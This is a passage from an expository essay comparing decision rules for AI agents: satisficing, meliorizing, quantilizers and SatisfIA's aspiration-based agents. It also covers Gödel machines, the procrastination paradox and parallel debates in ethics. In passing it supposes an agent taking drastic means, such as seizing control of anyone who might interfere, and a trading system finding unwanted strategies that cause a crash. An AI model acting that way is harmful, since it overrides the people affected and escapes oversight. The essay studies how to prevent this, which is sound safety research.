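The rule also assumes that the agent can tell whether an option is better than the status quo. Sometimes it cannot, even after thinking as hard as it likes. Suppose the woman has two weather forecasts and no idea how likely either is to be right. Four ways across town have these expected utilities:

| Option | If the first forecast is right | If the second is right |
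|---|---|---|
| Bus | 66 | 66 |
| Ferry | 80 | 50 |
| Tram | 60 | 62 |
| Coach | 75 | 70 |

The coach is better than the bus whichever forecast is right. The ferry is better than the bus under one forecast and worse under the other, and she cannot average the values without odds for the forecasts. The ferry and the bus are not equally good. If they were, a slightly better ferry, worth 81 and 51, would beat the bus, but it does not.

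She could follow a cautious rule and switch only to something better on every forecast. She would then leave the bus for the coach but not for the ferry. If she had planned on the ferry, she would have kept to that instead, so her starting point determines her choice when her preferences don't rank the options. A more permissive rule would let her switch to anything that isn't worse on every forecast. But she could then go from the bus to the ferry and from the ferry to the tram, which is worse than the bus on both forecasts. This can never happen under the cautious rule, because each switch leaves her better off on every forecast, and so does any series of switches.

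The drawback of this caution is that she would also refuse a ferry worth 100 on one forecast and 65 on the other. She can avoid relying on her starting point by judging each option by its worst case, and Schmidhuber allows a Gödel machine to have a utility function of this sort. The coach then scores 70, the bus 66, the tram 60 and the ferry 50, so she can rank them all, but the ranking ignores how each option does on its better forecast.

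When a Gödel machine can prove neither that a rewrite is better than its present program nor that it is worse, it is in much the same position as the cautious woman. It keeps its present program, though it might have kept the rewrite if it had started with that instead.

### Improving a whole set of plans

An agent usually has many plans at once, and a new one can affect the rest. The philosopher John Pollock developed a version of stepwise improvement for this situation in *Locally Global Planning* (2000). He distinguishes local plans, such as a plan to deliver a parcel or recharge a battery, from the master plan, which combines all the local plans an agent has adopted. As a first approximation, he holds that an agent should adopt a local plan if adding it makes the master plan more valuable.

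In *Against Optimality*, Pollock rejects the more obvious rule of adopting a plan if no competing plan has a higher expected value. He gives the example of an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Delivering it to the first office is easier, but delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery may be worth more, because recharging is useful. Delivering it to the first office and then recharging is worth more still, and useful errands can be added to either plan indefinitely. Since almost every plan has a competitor that beats it, the rule would leave the robot with no plan to adopt. Pollock warns that, for the same reason, there may be no best master plan.

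Comparing the whole master plan with and without the new plan avoids this problem, but the master plan may be very large. Pollock therefore lets the agent assume that its plans do not affect each other until it finds that they do. The value of the master plan is then the sum of the values of its parts, so the agent needs to evaluate only the new plan. If it later discovers a conflict, it revises its judgement. In one of Pollock's examples, a plan to eat vanilla ice cream loses much of its appeal if the agent has also adopted a plan to eat a dill pickle first. Pollock's agent goes ahead unless it sees a reason not to, without the proof that a Gödel machine needs before it changes anything. This approach is much easier to follow in a complicated world, but it does not guarantee that every change is an improvement.

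Pollock called his rule a first approximation because some plans are worth adopting only if the agent drops others, and some are worth adopting only as a group. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of lead with a truck that can carry both at once, at some risk to its springs. Suppose delivering the gold is worth 50 and the lead 40, each trip costs 5, and overloading the truck costs 20 on average in damage. Taking both at once is worth 90 − 5 − 20 = 65, while two separate trips are worth 90 − 10 = 80. If the agent has already planned the single trip, replacing it with a trip for the gold alone lowers the value to 45, and a trip for the lead alone lowers it to 35. A meliorizer that considers one new plan at a time therefore rejects both replacements and keeps its plan to overload the truck.

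It would find the better arrangement if the suggester proposed the two trips together. But an agent cannot test every combination. Pollock points out that 300 local plans, a realistic number in his view, can be combined in about 10⁹⁰ ways. Even if the agent considered only pairs, it would have 44,850 to evaluate.

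## Satisficing when the stakes are high

A satisficer may give up what it has for something worse, as the woman with the interview would if she swapped her taxi for the train. She would lose little, but in their 2013 paper on self-modifying agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give an example in which an agent with the same freedom could lose everything it was sure of gaining.

### A lottery that is good enough

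The agent in their example satisfices on expected utility. Its threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵, and it knows a plan that yields 10¹⁶, five times as much. It could also enter this lottery:

| Result | Probability | Utility | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known plan succeeds | 30% | 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Nothing happens | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| A disaster | 10% | −10¹⁶ | −1 × 10¹⁵ |

The contributions add up to exactly the threshold, 2 × 10¹⁵, so the lottery is acceptable if the average only has to reach the threshold, but not if it has to exceed it. The difference hardly matters, since moving one percentage point from "nothing" to "success" raises the average to 2.1 × 10¹⁵, which passes either way.

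The threshold permits worse lotteries than this one. A 60% chance of the plan and a 40% chance of the disaster also average 2 × 10¹⁵. If the plan is worth *G*, the disaster is worth −*L* and the threshold is *T*, a mixture of the two meets the threshold if the chance of disaster is at most (*G* − *T*)/(*G* + *L*). Raising the threshold to 9 × 10¹⁵ cuts the highest permitted chance from 40% to 5%, which is still high for a disaster the agent could have avoided altogether.

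Arbital gives a smaller case, without a disaster, in which its agent has a threshold of 0.95 and a policy worth 0.98. The agent may choose at random between that policy and a worthless one, as long as it follows the good policy about 97% of the time, because 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95. Choosing this way gives up some utility for no benefit.

The argument against satisficing in both cases has four premises:

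1. The rule permits any option whose expected utility reaches the threshold.
2. The agent has an option well above the threshold.
3. Another option is much riskier or more wasteful but still reaches the threshold.
4. The rule has no preference among the options it permits.

It follows that the agent may take the bad option even when the good one is available. The first premise is the definition of the rule. The third is almost always true when the second is, because an agent that can toss a coin can mix its good option with a bad one. Setting the threshold at the value of the best option would make the second premise false, but the agent would then have to know that value, and the rule would amount to maximizing.

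The argument depends on the remaining premise, the fourth. If the rule also told the agent how to choose among acceptable options, the agent could reject the lottery without raising its threshold. Simon's procedure does tell the agent how to choose, by having it take the first acceptable option it finds. An agent that finds the 10¹⁶ plan first will carry it out and never consider the lottery, but one that finds the lottery first will enter it. How dangerous the satisficer is therefore depends on its suggester, which the rule does not constrain.

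### Agents that want the best chance of success

The lottery is a problem for agents that apply the threshold to expected utility. An agent that wants the highest chance of reaching 2 × 10¹⁵ would refuse it, because the plan reaches that level for certain and the lottery only 30% of the time. An agent that caps utility at the threshold would also refuse it, because counting every success as only 2 × 10¹⁵ lowers the lottery's average to −4 × 10¹⁴.

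But an agent that maximizes its chance of success can be reckless when it is short of its target. Suppose a gambler holds 50, needs 100, and can only make even-money bets, each with a 45% chance of winning. If she stakes everything at once, her chance of success is 45%. If she bets 1 at a time until she reaches 100 or has nothing left, it is only about 0.004%.

To find that figure, let *P*(*i*) be her chance of reaching 100 when she holds *i*. After one bet she holds *i* + 1 with probability 0.45 and *i* − 1 with probability 0.55, so

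*P*(*i*) = 0.45 × *P*(*i* + 1) + 0.55 × *P*(*i* − 1)

Rearranging this gives

*P*(*i* + 1) − *P*(*i*) = (0.55/0.45) × [*P*(*i*) − *P*(*i* − 1)]

Each additional unit of money therefore adds *r* = 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22 times as much to her chance as the unit before it. Her chance is 0 with no money and 1 with 100, so her chance with 50 is the share of the total that the first 50 units contribute:

*P*(50) = (*r*⁵⁰ − 1)/(*r*¹⁰⁰ − 1) = 1/(*r*⁵⁰ + 1)

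Since *r*⁵⁰ is about 22,800, she succeeds about once in 22,800 attempts.

Small bets do so badly because she loses on average a tenth of whatever she stakes, and small bets make her stake more in total. Staking everything means staking 50 once, which costs her 5 on average. Betting 1 at a time takes about 500 bets, so she stakes about 500 in total and loses nearly all her money. In *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965), Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats "bold play" in a game of this kind, with the odds against the gambler. Under bold play, she stakes all she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With 75 she would stake 25, and if she lost she would stake the remaining 50, so her chance of reaching the target is 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.6975.

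Bold play is the right strategy for someone who truly gets nothing from any sum below 100. For anyone else it is a poor one, because she could keep her 50 by not betting. If her utility is simply the amount of money she has, the rules come apart as follows:

| What the agent does | Has a sure plan worth 10¹⁶, needs 2 × 10¹⁵ | Has 50, needs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any option with enough expected utility | May enter the lottery | Finds nothing acceptable |
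| Maximizes its chance of reaching the threshold | Carries out the plan | Stakes everything |
| Maximizes expected utility, capped at the threshold | Carries out the plan | Keeps its 50 |

The agent with the cap does best in these two cases. It cares how far it falls short of its target, so it considers a loss of 10¹⁶ worse than ending with nothing. The agent that counts only successes considers those two failures equally bad, so it would risk any loss for a slightly better chance of reaching its target.

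However, the cap does not make an agent moderate in other respects. The agent still gains by becoming slightly surer of reaching the threshold. If it can do that only by drastic means, such as taking control of anyone who might interfere, it has no reason to hold back unless its utility function counts the harm.

### The same objection in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about satisficing. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. In the usual version, an act is right only if no available alternative has better consequences. Critics object that this is too demanding, since most people could do more good by giving up more of their money and time. Under satisficing consequentialism, an act is right if its consequences are good enough.

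In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objected that the theory permits people to prevent a better outcome for no gain. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) describes two of the versions he attacked. One permits any act whose utility is at least some fixed number, and the other permits any act whose utility is within a fixed distance of the best. Suppose the utility will be 150 if a man does nothing, and he goes out of his way to reduce it to 100. He acts rightly under the first version if the fixed number is 100, and under the second if the permitted distance is 50.

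A case from the philosopher Tim Mulgan, which Rogers discusses, shows how bad satisficing can be when the stakes are high. Mary is standing on a bridge with a heavy sandbag and a bystander named Bob. A trolley carrying ten passengers is heading for a cliff. She can save all ten by throwing the sandbag onto the track, or by shooting Bob so that his body falls in front of the trolley. If saving ten of the eleven people is good enough, satisficing permits her to shoot Bob.

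Rogers replies by limiting when someone may settle for less. Bradley had considered a version that permits a worse outcome only if the better one would leave the agent worse off. This rules out preventing good for no reason, but it lets someone forgo an enormous benefit to others to avoid a trivial loss. Rogers therefore requires that the sacrifice needed for the better outcome be comparatively significant. Mary has to throw the sandbag, because doing so requires little or no sacrifice. Under a further condition for small benefits, a man relaxing on a bench need not walk to a snack stand for a candy bar that he would enjoy only slightly more than staying put. Rogers concedes that judgements about which sacrifices are significant will be largely intuitive.

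In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell sets a threshold for how much an act burdens the agent, not for how good its outcome is. An act is permissible if every better available act is both unacceptably burdensome and more burdensome than the act itself. Chappell measures burden by the willpower an act takes, not by what the agent gives up. For example, someone who set up a large donation while sleepwalking would need less willpower to let it go through than to make the same donation from scratch.

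Suppose morality can demand at most 10 units of effort from a man with these options:

| Option | Effort | Good done | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | No |
| Give a tenth of his savings | 8 | 50 | Yes |
| Give half to a good charity | 30 | 150 | No |
| Give half to the best charity | 30 | 200 | Yes |

He need not give half, but if he does, he must give it where it does the most good, because choosing the better charity takes no more effort. Bradley's objection fails against this view, because under it nobody may prevent a better outcome that they could have had for the same effort or less.

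Slater, in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, objects to the third row of the table, arguing that Chappell's attempt to redeem satisficing fails. Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, illustrates one of Slater's arguments with someone who gives all her savings to a charity that studies an illness her late mother had hoped to cure, although another charity would do slightly more good. Few people would condemn her. Chappell could allow her choice by counting her slight preference as a difference in burden. But then Chappell would also have to allow someone who runs into a burning building at great personal risk to save two people and leave a third because he doesn't much like him.

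Slater also objects to a fixed ceiling on effort, because an act just above the ceiling might do vastly more good than anything below it. Chappell anticipated this and suggested that the ceiling should vary, so that nobody is permitted to do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Weber finds this answer inadequate and proposes a version of satisficing with no absolute limit on burdens.

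These disputes concern what people can demand of each other, and an artificial agent may have no burdens of that kind. The replies to Bradley still apply to the lottery, though. Rogers and Chappell would both forbid it if the plan is no harder for the agent than the lottery. But both require the agent to take the best of the options that are equally easy for it, so an agent that found every option equally easy would have to maximize. If the effort of searching counts as a burden, the agent may stop looking early, but it may not reject a better option it has already found, which is close to the "best so far" that Simon came to prefer.

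### Choosing the safest acceptable option

Another fix is to keep the threshold and have the agent choose the least risky of the acceptable options. With a threshold of 2 × 10¹⁵, it would choose the plan over the lottery because the plan cannot fail.

This rule differs from maximizing, as the interview example shows. If the woman sets her threshold at 70, the bicycle, train and taxi are all acceptable. Her chance of missing the interview is zero if she goes by bicycle, 10% by train and 5% by taxi. Under the tie-break, she takes the bicycle, which is worth 73, although the taxi is worth 92. If she sets her threshold at 75, the bicycle is no longer acceptable and she takes the taxi.

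She gives up 19 points by cycling, which her own goals don't justify, because her utilities already account for how bad it would be to miss the interview. The tie-break therefore makes sense only if she doubts her figures. She may suspect that she has underestimated the harm of missing the interview or overestimated the taxi's reliability. An agent with high stakes and a rough model of the world has good reason for such doubts, and may accept a lower average utility to avoid the outcomes it understands least.

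The agent also has to find several acceptable options before it can pick the safest, which takes some of the effort that satisficing is meant to save. And it needs a sound measure of risk. If it ranks options by the chance of any loss, it will prefer a 1% chance of losing everything to a 2% chance of losing a little.

A tie-break towards small side effects has a similar difficulty. The agent needs a way to measure how much an option changes the world apart from its intended result. If it measures change against what would have happened had it done nothing, rescuing a drowning bystander counts as a side effect and letting her drown does not. The threshold at least keeps the agent from always doing nothing, provided that doing nothing falls short of it.

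### Drawing at random from a trusted source

So far the agent's utility function has been right, and a maximizer would have refused the lottery because it was a bad choice by the agent's own goals. But maximizing becomes dangerous when the utility function leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system whose task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. The more thoroughly such a system searches for profit, the more likely it is to find a strategy nobody wanted.

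Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, designed the quantilizer for this situation. It needs a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each. The list could describe what competent human traders do. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

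The design limits expected harm even if the harm is missing from the utility function. Let *B*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* in the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the rest so that their probabilities add to 1. Since the rest had a total probability of *q*, it multiplies each by 1/*q*, and so for every action

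*Q*(*a*) ≤ *B*(*a*)/*q*

Now let *h*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by *h*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as the base distribution. If one in a thousand of the traders' actions would cause a crash, the chance that the quantilizer causes one is at most one in a hundred per draw. It reaches that limit only if every action that causes a crash is in the top tenth for profit. Drawing from the top 1% raises the limit to one in ten, and drawing from the top 0.1% leaves no guarantee. A maximizer is the extreme case, in which the top fraction contains only the single best action.

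No other rule can guarantee the same limit on expected harm and achieve higher expected stated utility. A rule that made some action more than ten times as likely as in the base distribution would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. So a rule that keeps the limit whatever the harm turns out to be can multiply each action's probability by at most ten. Within that constraint, expected stated utility is highest when the rule multiplies the probabilities of the top tenth by ten and drops everything else, as the quantilizer does.

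The same reasoning applies to an ordinary satisficer if its suggester draws options at random from the base distribution. Suppose that a tenth of the distribution meets the threshold and the satisficer takes the first option that passes. Its choice is then a random draw from the acceptable tenth, like a quantilizer's, and it examines ten options on average. It can still enter a terrible lottery, but at most ten times as often as the trusted source proposes one. A higher threshold makes acceptable options rarer, so the search takes longer and this limit on harm becomes weaker.

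How safe and useful a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. If human traders often cause crashes, a limit of ten times their average harm offers little protection. If they never come up with a really good strategy, the quantilizer won't either, since it draws only from what they might do.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of decisions. If each of six decisions is a separate draw from the top tenth, a particular sequence of six actions can become a million times as likely as in the base distribution. That matters when the harm comes from the whole sequence, as when individually harmless trades add up to a harmful series. The quantilizer can avoid this by drawing a complete plan at once, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

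In a discussion published by Forethought, a proponent of building risk-averse AI systems said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. The risk-averse systems could still maximize expected utility, but they would get less and less utility from each further gain, so they would have less reason to gamble for a very large prize.

### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

A satisficer with a threshold of 100 is still free to pursue 1,000. SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, studies agents that aim for a particular value and have no reason to exceed it. The project began in 2023 on the premise that a powerful AI system should not maximize any function of the state of the world. Its agents have an "aspiration", which in the simplest case is a number that the expected total of some quantity must equal.

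For example, an agent might want to bring home three apples on average. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3. At the market it can buy one pack of three apples or two. It can also stay at home. The agent first works out the lowest and highest expected totals that each action can lead to:

| First action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
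|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |

Any aspiration between 0 and 6 is feasible. If an action's range includes the aspiration, the agent can take that action. Otherwise it picks one action that falls short and one that overshoots, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. After each step it adjusts the aspiration to what is now possible. SatisfIA proves that the expected total equals the original aspiration, as long as the agent's model of the world is accurate.

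With an aspiration of three apples, the agent could walk and buy one pack, which gives it exactly three. It could also take public transport. Three is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent reaches the market, it aims for 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and tosses a coin to decide between one pack and two. Overall, it comes home with none, three or six apples, each with probability 1/3. Both options average three apples.

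Like a threshold, an exact target on its own therefore does not rule out dangerous ways of meeting it. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that has to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could meet this target on average by choosing at random, with suitable odds, between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid such outcomes, the project's algorithms use intermediate actions where they can and add safety criteria for choosing among them.

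Simple criteria are unreliable. In another of SatisfIA's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. One criterion is to keep the remaining target near the middle of what is still possible, which is meant to prevent extreme actions. With this criterion, the agent harvests the maximum on each of the first two days. Another criterion is to keep each day's harvest moderate. With this one, the agent does nothing for four days, harvests two apples on the fifth and has to harvest six on each of the last two. Adding the criteria together produces harvests of six, four and two on the first three days, so the agent still starts with an extreme action.

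These criteria fail because they cover only one step at a time. The project has also proposed criteria that cover later steps, such as how much disorder the agent could cause from the position it is about to enter. But a list of safety criteria can leave something out, just as a utility function can, and an agent that strictly minimized its score on such a list would again be optimizing a faulty measure. SatisfIA therefore recommends that the agent favour actions with good safety scores but still choose partly at random.

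*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The aspiration is a set of acceptable combinations of apples, oranges and cost, and the agent has to bring the expected totals inside that set. The set must be convex, meaning the average of any two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

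Computing every combination of expected totals the agent could achieve would take a lot of work, so the algorithm starts from a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities. With two quantities, the expected totals of the three reference policies form the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any point inside it by mixing the policies. At each step, the agent chooses one candidate action freely and others in the direction of each corner, which can correct for the free choice. It then picks among them at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals acceptable and give the free choice as much weight as possible. Safety criteria can guide the free choice without endangering the target. The algorithm is fairly efficient, because its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model.

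Dima and colleagues guarantee the result only for a finite model of the world in which the agent can never return to an earlier state, and the model has to be right. Real environments are far larger, and an agent usually has to learn how they work as it goes. The guarantee also covers only averages, so a shopper who came home with twenty pieces of fruit half the time and nothing the other half would meet the target of ten.

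Restricting optimization may also make a system less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers limiting how much an AI system optimizes while it is running, as a safeguard against bad behaviour that nobody noticed during training. The paper predicts that performance would drop significantly, because the limits would restrict all of the system's planning, and does not expect the safeguard to be worthwhile. The loss should depend on the task. A shopper who wants ten pieces of fruit loses nothing by stopping at ten, but a system searching for the most effective drug does worse whenever it settles for a less effective one.

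## Meliorizing when the stakes are high

A meliorizer that had already adopted the plan worth 10¹⁶ would turn down Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's lottery, because the lottery is worth only a fifth as much. But an existing plan protects an agent only if the plan is good. If it leads to disaster, almost any alternative is an improvement, and a meliorizer can then go wrong, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show with the example of an asteroid.

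### An improvement that ends the search

An asteroid is approaching, and under the agent's current plan all seven billion people on Earth will die. The suggester proposes a new program that would save 1,000 of them and make no further improvements. If utility is the number of lives saved, the argument has four premises:

1. The current plan saves nobody.
2. The new program saves 1,000 people.
3. The rule accepts any option with a higher expected utility than the current plan.
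4. Once the new program is running, the agent stops looking for anything better.

The first three premises imply that the agent installs the new program, because 1,000 survivors is more than none. The fourth implies that everyone else dies, even if the old program would have found a way to deflect the asteroid an hour later.

The harm depends on the fourth premise. If the new program searched as well as the old one, installing it would do no harm. The agent could still switch to a plan that saves everyone if it found one, and if it didn't, 1,000 people who would have died would survive.

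A swap can also do damage by making the search slightly worse. Suppose the old program has three chances in a million of finding a plan that saves everyone. The new program saves 1,000 people but uses computing time that the search needed, which leaves two chances in a million. Keeping the old program is worth 0.000003 × 7 billion = 21,000 lives on average. Switching is worth about 14,000 from the remaining search plus the 1,000, or 15,000 in all. In general, if *p* is the old program's chance of finding the full rescue and *p*′ the new one's, the agent should refuse the swap when

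(*p* − *p*′) × 7,000,000,000 > (1 − *p*′) × 1,000

When both chances are small, a loss of more than about one chance in seven million is enough to make the swap a mistake.

### Schmidhuber's optimality theorem

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber considers whether his own design is greedy in this way. The machine rewrites itself when it proves that a particular rewrite is better than leaving its program alone, so it seems to compare its program with one option at a time. He answers with the Global Optimality Theorem, which assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent and that its utility function can be formalized. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine carries out a rewrite after proving the target theorem, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later.

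The proof relies on the machine's status quo including continued search, so the utility of not switching already includes the value of every later rewrite the search might produce, possibly infinitely many. If waiting for one of them were better, a machine with consistent axioms could not prove that it should switch now. Under the weak form of the rule, the theorem guarantees only that switching is at least as good as waiting.

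The comparison also covers how one rewrite affects the next. If a program would make no further improvements, the machine counts the value of those missed improvements against it.

In the asteroid case, the machine compares the 1,000 lives with the value of searching on. Suppose the offer lapses if the machine refuses it, and further search will either save everyone, with probability *p*, or save nobody. Refusing is the better choice if

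*p* × 7,000,000,000 > 1,000

which means that *p* must exceed 1 in 7 million. The required chance is higher when the offer is better. To refuse a program that saves 70 million people, the agent would need a chance of more than 1 in 100, and to refuse one that saves half of humanity, more than 1 in 2. Partial rescues count in favour of waiting too. One chance in a thousand of finding a plan that saves a million people is worth 1,000 lives by itself.

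The value of waiting shrinks as the asteroid gets closer. Suppose each day of searching has one chance in 100 million of producing the full rescue, so that a day is worth about 70 lives, and no other offers will come. With 15 days left, waiting is worth 1,050 lives, so the agent should refuse the offer of 1,000. With 14 days left, waiting is worth 980, so it should accept. If the offer stays open, the agent can keep searching and accept it on the last day if it has found nothing better.

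"Globally optimal" here means that the machine has to do better than waiting, not better than every possible program. A plan to save everyone may exist, but if the machine has only one chance in ten million of finding it in time, waiting would save 700 lives on average, and the machine is right to settle for 1,000. If a better proof searcher raised the chance to one in a million, waiting would save 7,000 on average, and the machine would be right to refuse the 1,000. Schmidhuber therefore claims optimality only relative to the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

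### What the agent has to expect beforehand

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff reply that this defence depends on the suggester later finding the full rescue, and on the agent being able to expect that beforehand. Refusing the 1,000 saves nobody if the suggester would never have found the full rescue. If it would have found the rescue but the agent has no reason to expect this, the agent accepts the 1,000 and the search ends.

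To put a value on waiting, the agent has to judge the suggester's ideas before seeing them. A record of past successes helps if the problems were similar. A suggester that has solved one in a hundred comparable emergencies has a success rate far above the break-even chance. But few agents will have a record of stopping asteroids. Without one, it is hard to tell one chance in a million from one in a hundred million, even though the agent should refuse the 1,000 in the first case and accept it in the second.

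The theorem still holds despite this objection, but the quality of the agent's choice depends on its forecast of its own search. In the asteroid case a rough forecast may be enough, because the break-even chance is so low that an agent with even slight confidence in its suggester should refuse. It then gives up 1,000 certain survivors for a full rescue that will almost certainly not happen. If it puts the chance of a full rescue at one in a million, refusing is right by its own utility function, even though everyone dies in 999,999 cases out of a million.

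If Fallenstein and Soares are right that a Gödel machine cannot prove a rewrite strictly better than waiting, an agent that insists on proof might refuse the 1,000 even when it has no real prospect of finding anything better. Schmidhuber concedes that in some environments, with some utility functions, the machine can never prove any target theorem.

In earlier work, he relied on experience rather than the proofs used by the Gödel machine. His "success-story algorithm" lets a program modify itself and periodically undoes the modifications that have not led to faster reward over the program's life so far. Because it measures reward up to the present, it can also undo a change that looked good at first but led to worse changes later. An agent that makes many small, reversible changes can therefore learn which improvements hinder later ones. An agent facing an asteroid can't learn this way because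 it gets only one attempt, and a program that has stopped making improvements may not undo its own installation.

A satisficer does not need to predict what its search will find, but its threshold can be too high or too low. Suppose the program that saves 1,000 people is the first proposal and lapses if the agent refuses it. The table shows how many people each agent saves, depending on what the suggester would have proposed later.

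| Agent | A full rescue comes next | Nothing better comes |
|---|---|---|
| Meliorizer that compares only with its present plan | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Meliorizer that puts the chance of a full rescue above 1 in 7 million | Everyone | Nobody |
| Satisficer, threshold 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisficer, threshold 1 million | Everyone | Nobody |

With a threshold of 1,000 lives, the satisficer settles for the same offer as the simple meliorizer. With a threshold of one million, it keeps searching, which is wise if something better is coming. But it would also refuse to save 1,000 people if that were the last offer before the impact, and everyone would die. A threshold of one million makes sense while further search is worth about a million lives, as it is when the chance of saving everyone is about 1 in 7,000. In the final hour, further search may be worth nothing. A meliorizer that counts the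 value of further search will then accept any rescue, but the satisficer will do so only if it has lowered its threshold in time.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent may settle too early if it ignores its future search, or never act if it relies too much on its future self. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is for a button to be pressed, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

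The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or hold off again, and it will hold off only if it has found a proof that it will still press the button eventually. Since the button gets pressed in both cases, the agent concludes that it can safely do nothing now. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, after the person who always plans to do the work later.

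Under the meliorizing rule, pressing the button is the default action and has a utility of 1. The agent may do nothing instead if it can prove that doing nothing is worth at least as much. Doing nothing is worth whatever the agent's action at the next step is worth. If the agent may assume that anything its later self proves is true, it can prove that its later self will achieve a utility of at least 1. The rule therefore allows the agent to do nothing, although doing nothing is actually worth 0.

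Each version of the agent is confident only because it relies on the next version, not because any version actually presses the button. A known deadline solves this problem. If the button stops working after step 100, the agent at step 100 has no later self to rely on and has to press. All the earlier versions can then safely leave the press to that one. Impatience also solves the problem. If each step of delay reduces the value of pressing by 1%, waiting is worth at most 99% as much as pressing now, so the agent presses at once. But an impatient agent has a different goal from one that does not care when it presses.

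Requiring a strict improvement helps in some versions of the case. Doing nothing cannot be worth more than 1, so an agent whose status quo is pressing, and who switches only to something better, will press. If its status quo is doing nothing, it must prove that pressing now is better than waiting, but an agent that trusts its later self thinks the two are equally good. The strict rule also fails if waiting seems to have a small advantage, such as the button being slightly easier to reach tomorrow.

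Another remedy is to deny the agent this trust in itself. An agent that reasons from the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that everything it will later prove is true. It therefore cannot show that waiting is good enough, so it presses instead. Fallenstein and Soares regard this as a benefit of the Löbian obstacle, the lack of self-trust that also keeps an agent from approving harmless rewrites. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the paradox, at least in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system has nearly the same flaw.

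A more limited kind of trust may be enough for some purposes. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes joint work with Christiano on formal theories that an agent could use one after another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already built a sequence in which each theory proves that any statement the next one proves is true, but those theories also prove some false statements. The theories in the newer sequence prove only true statements, but each proves the next one reliable only for a restricted class of statements. These say that something checkable holds at every time, for example that the AI has not destroyed the world by then. "The agent will press the button at some time" is not in this class, so this trust does not cover the promise on which the procrastinating agent relies.

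People can procrastinate forever without making a logical error. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models a person who chooses from a menu of options and is only partly aware of her self-control problems. A menu can make matters worse. Suppose a woman has a leaking roof. She can patch it, which takes 2 units of effort and brings a benefit of 20, or repair it properly, which takes 30 and brings 60. Each day of delay reduces either benefit by 3, and she always counts the current day's effort double.

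| What she considers today | Benefit | Effort as she feels it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch today | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Patch tomorrow | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Repair today | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Repair tomorrow | 57 | 30 | 27 |

If patching were her only option, she would do it today. Because she could also repair the roof, she plans to do that tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the effort of the repair counts double again, so she puts it off again. She has turned down a modest improvement for a better one that she never carries out. If she knew she would keep putting off the repair, she would patch the roof today. Like the agent deciding whether to accept the 1,000, she needs to predict accurately what she will do if she waits.

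### Saving fewer at the same cost

Comparing an option only with the status quo can also go wrong when all the options are available at once and the agent has nothing to forecast. Joe Horton gives an example in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017), which Theron Pummer discusses in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). Two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, sacrifice her arms to save one child, or sacrifice her arms to save both.

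It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because the sacrifice is so large. It also seems wrong to save only one child, because saving both would require no greater sacrifice. Horton combines these judgements with the principle that if one act is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to do the permissible one rather than the wrong one. It follows that she ought to save neither child rather than only one. But if she dislikes one of the children and will never save both, morality should hardly discourage her from saving the other.

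Horton's own solution makes her duty depend on what she is willing to do. If she is unwilling to lose her arms for either child, she may do nothing. If she is willing to lose them for one, she can no longer give the sacrifice as her reason for not saving both. She then ought to save both, and if she is not going to do that, she ought to save one.

Pummer sees two difficulties with Horton's view. Anyone who makes a sacrifice for others must have been willing to make it, so on this view nobody who does so goes beyond the call of duty. The view also has the odd implication that if two bystanders both keep their arms, and one was willing to give them up while the other was entirely unwilling, only the willing one has done wrong.

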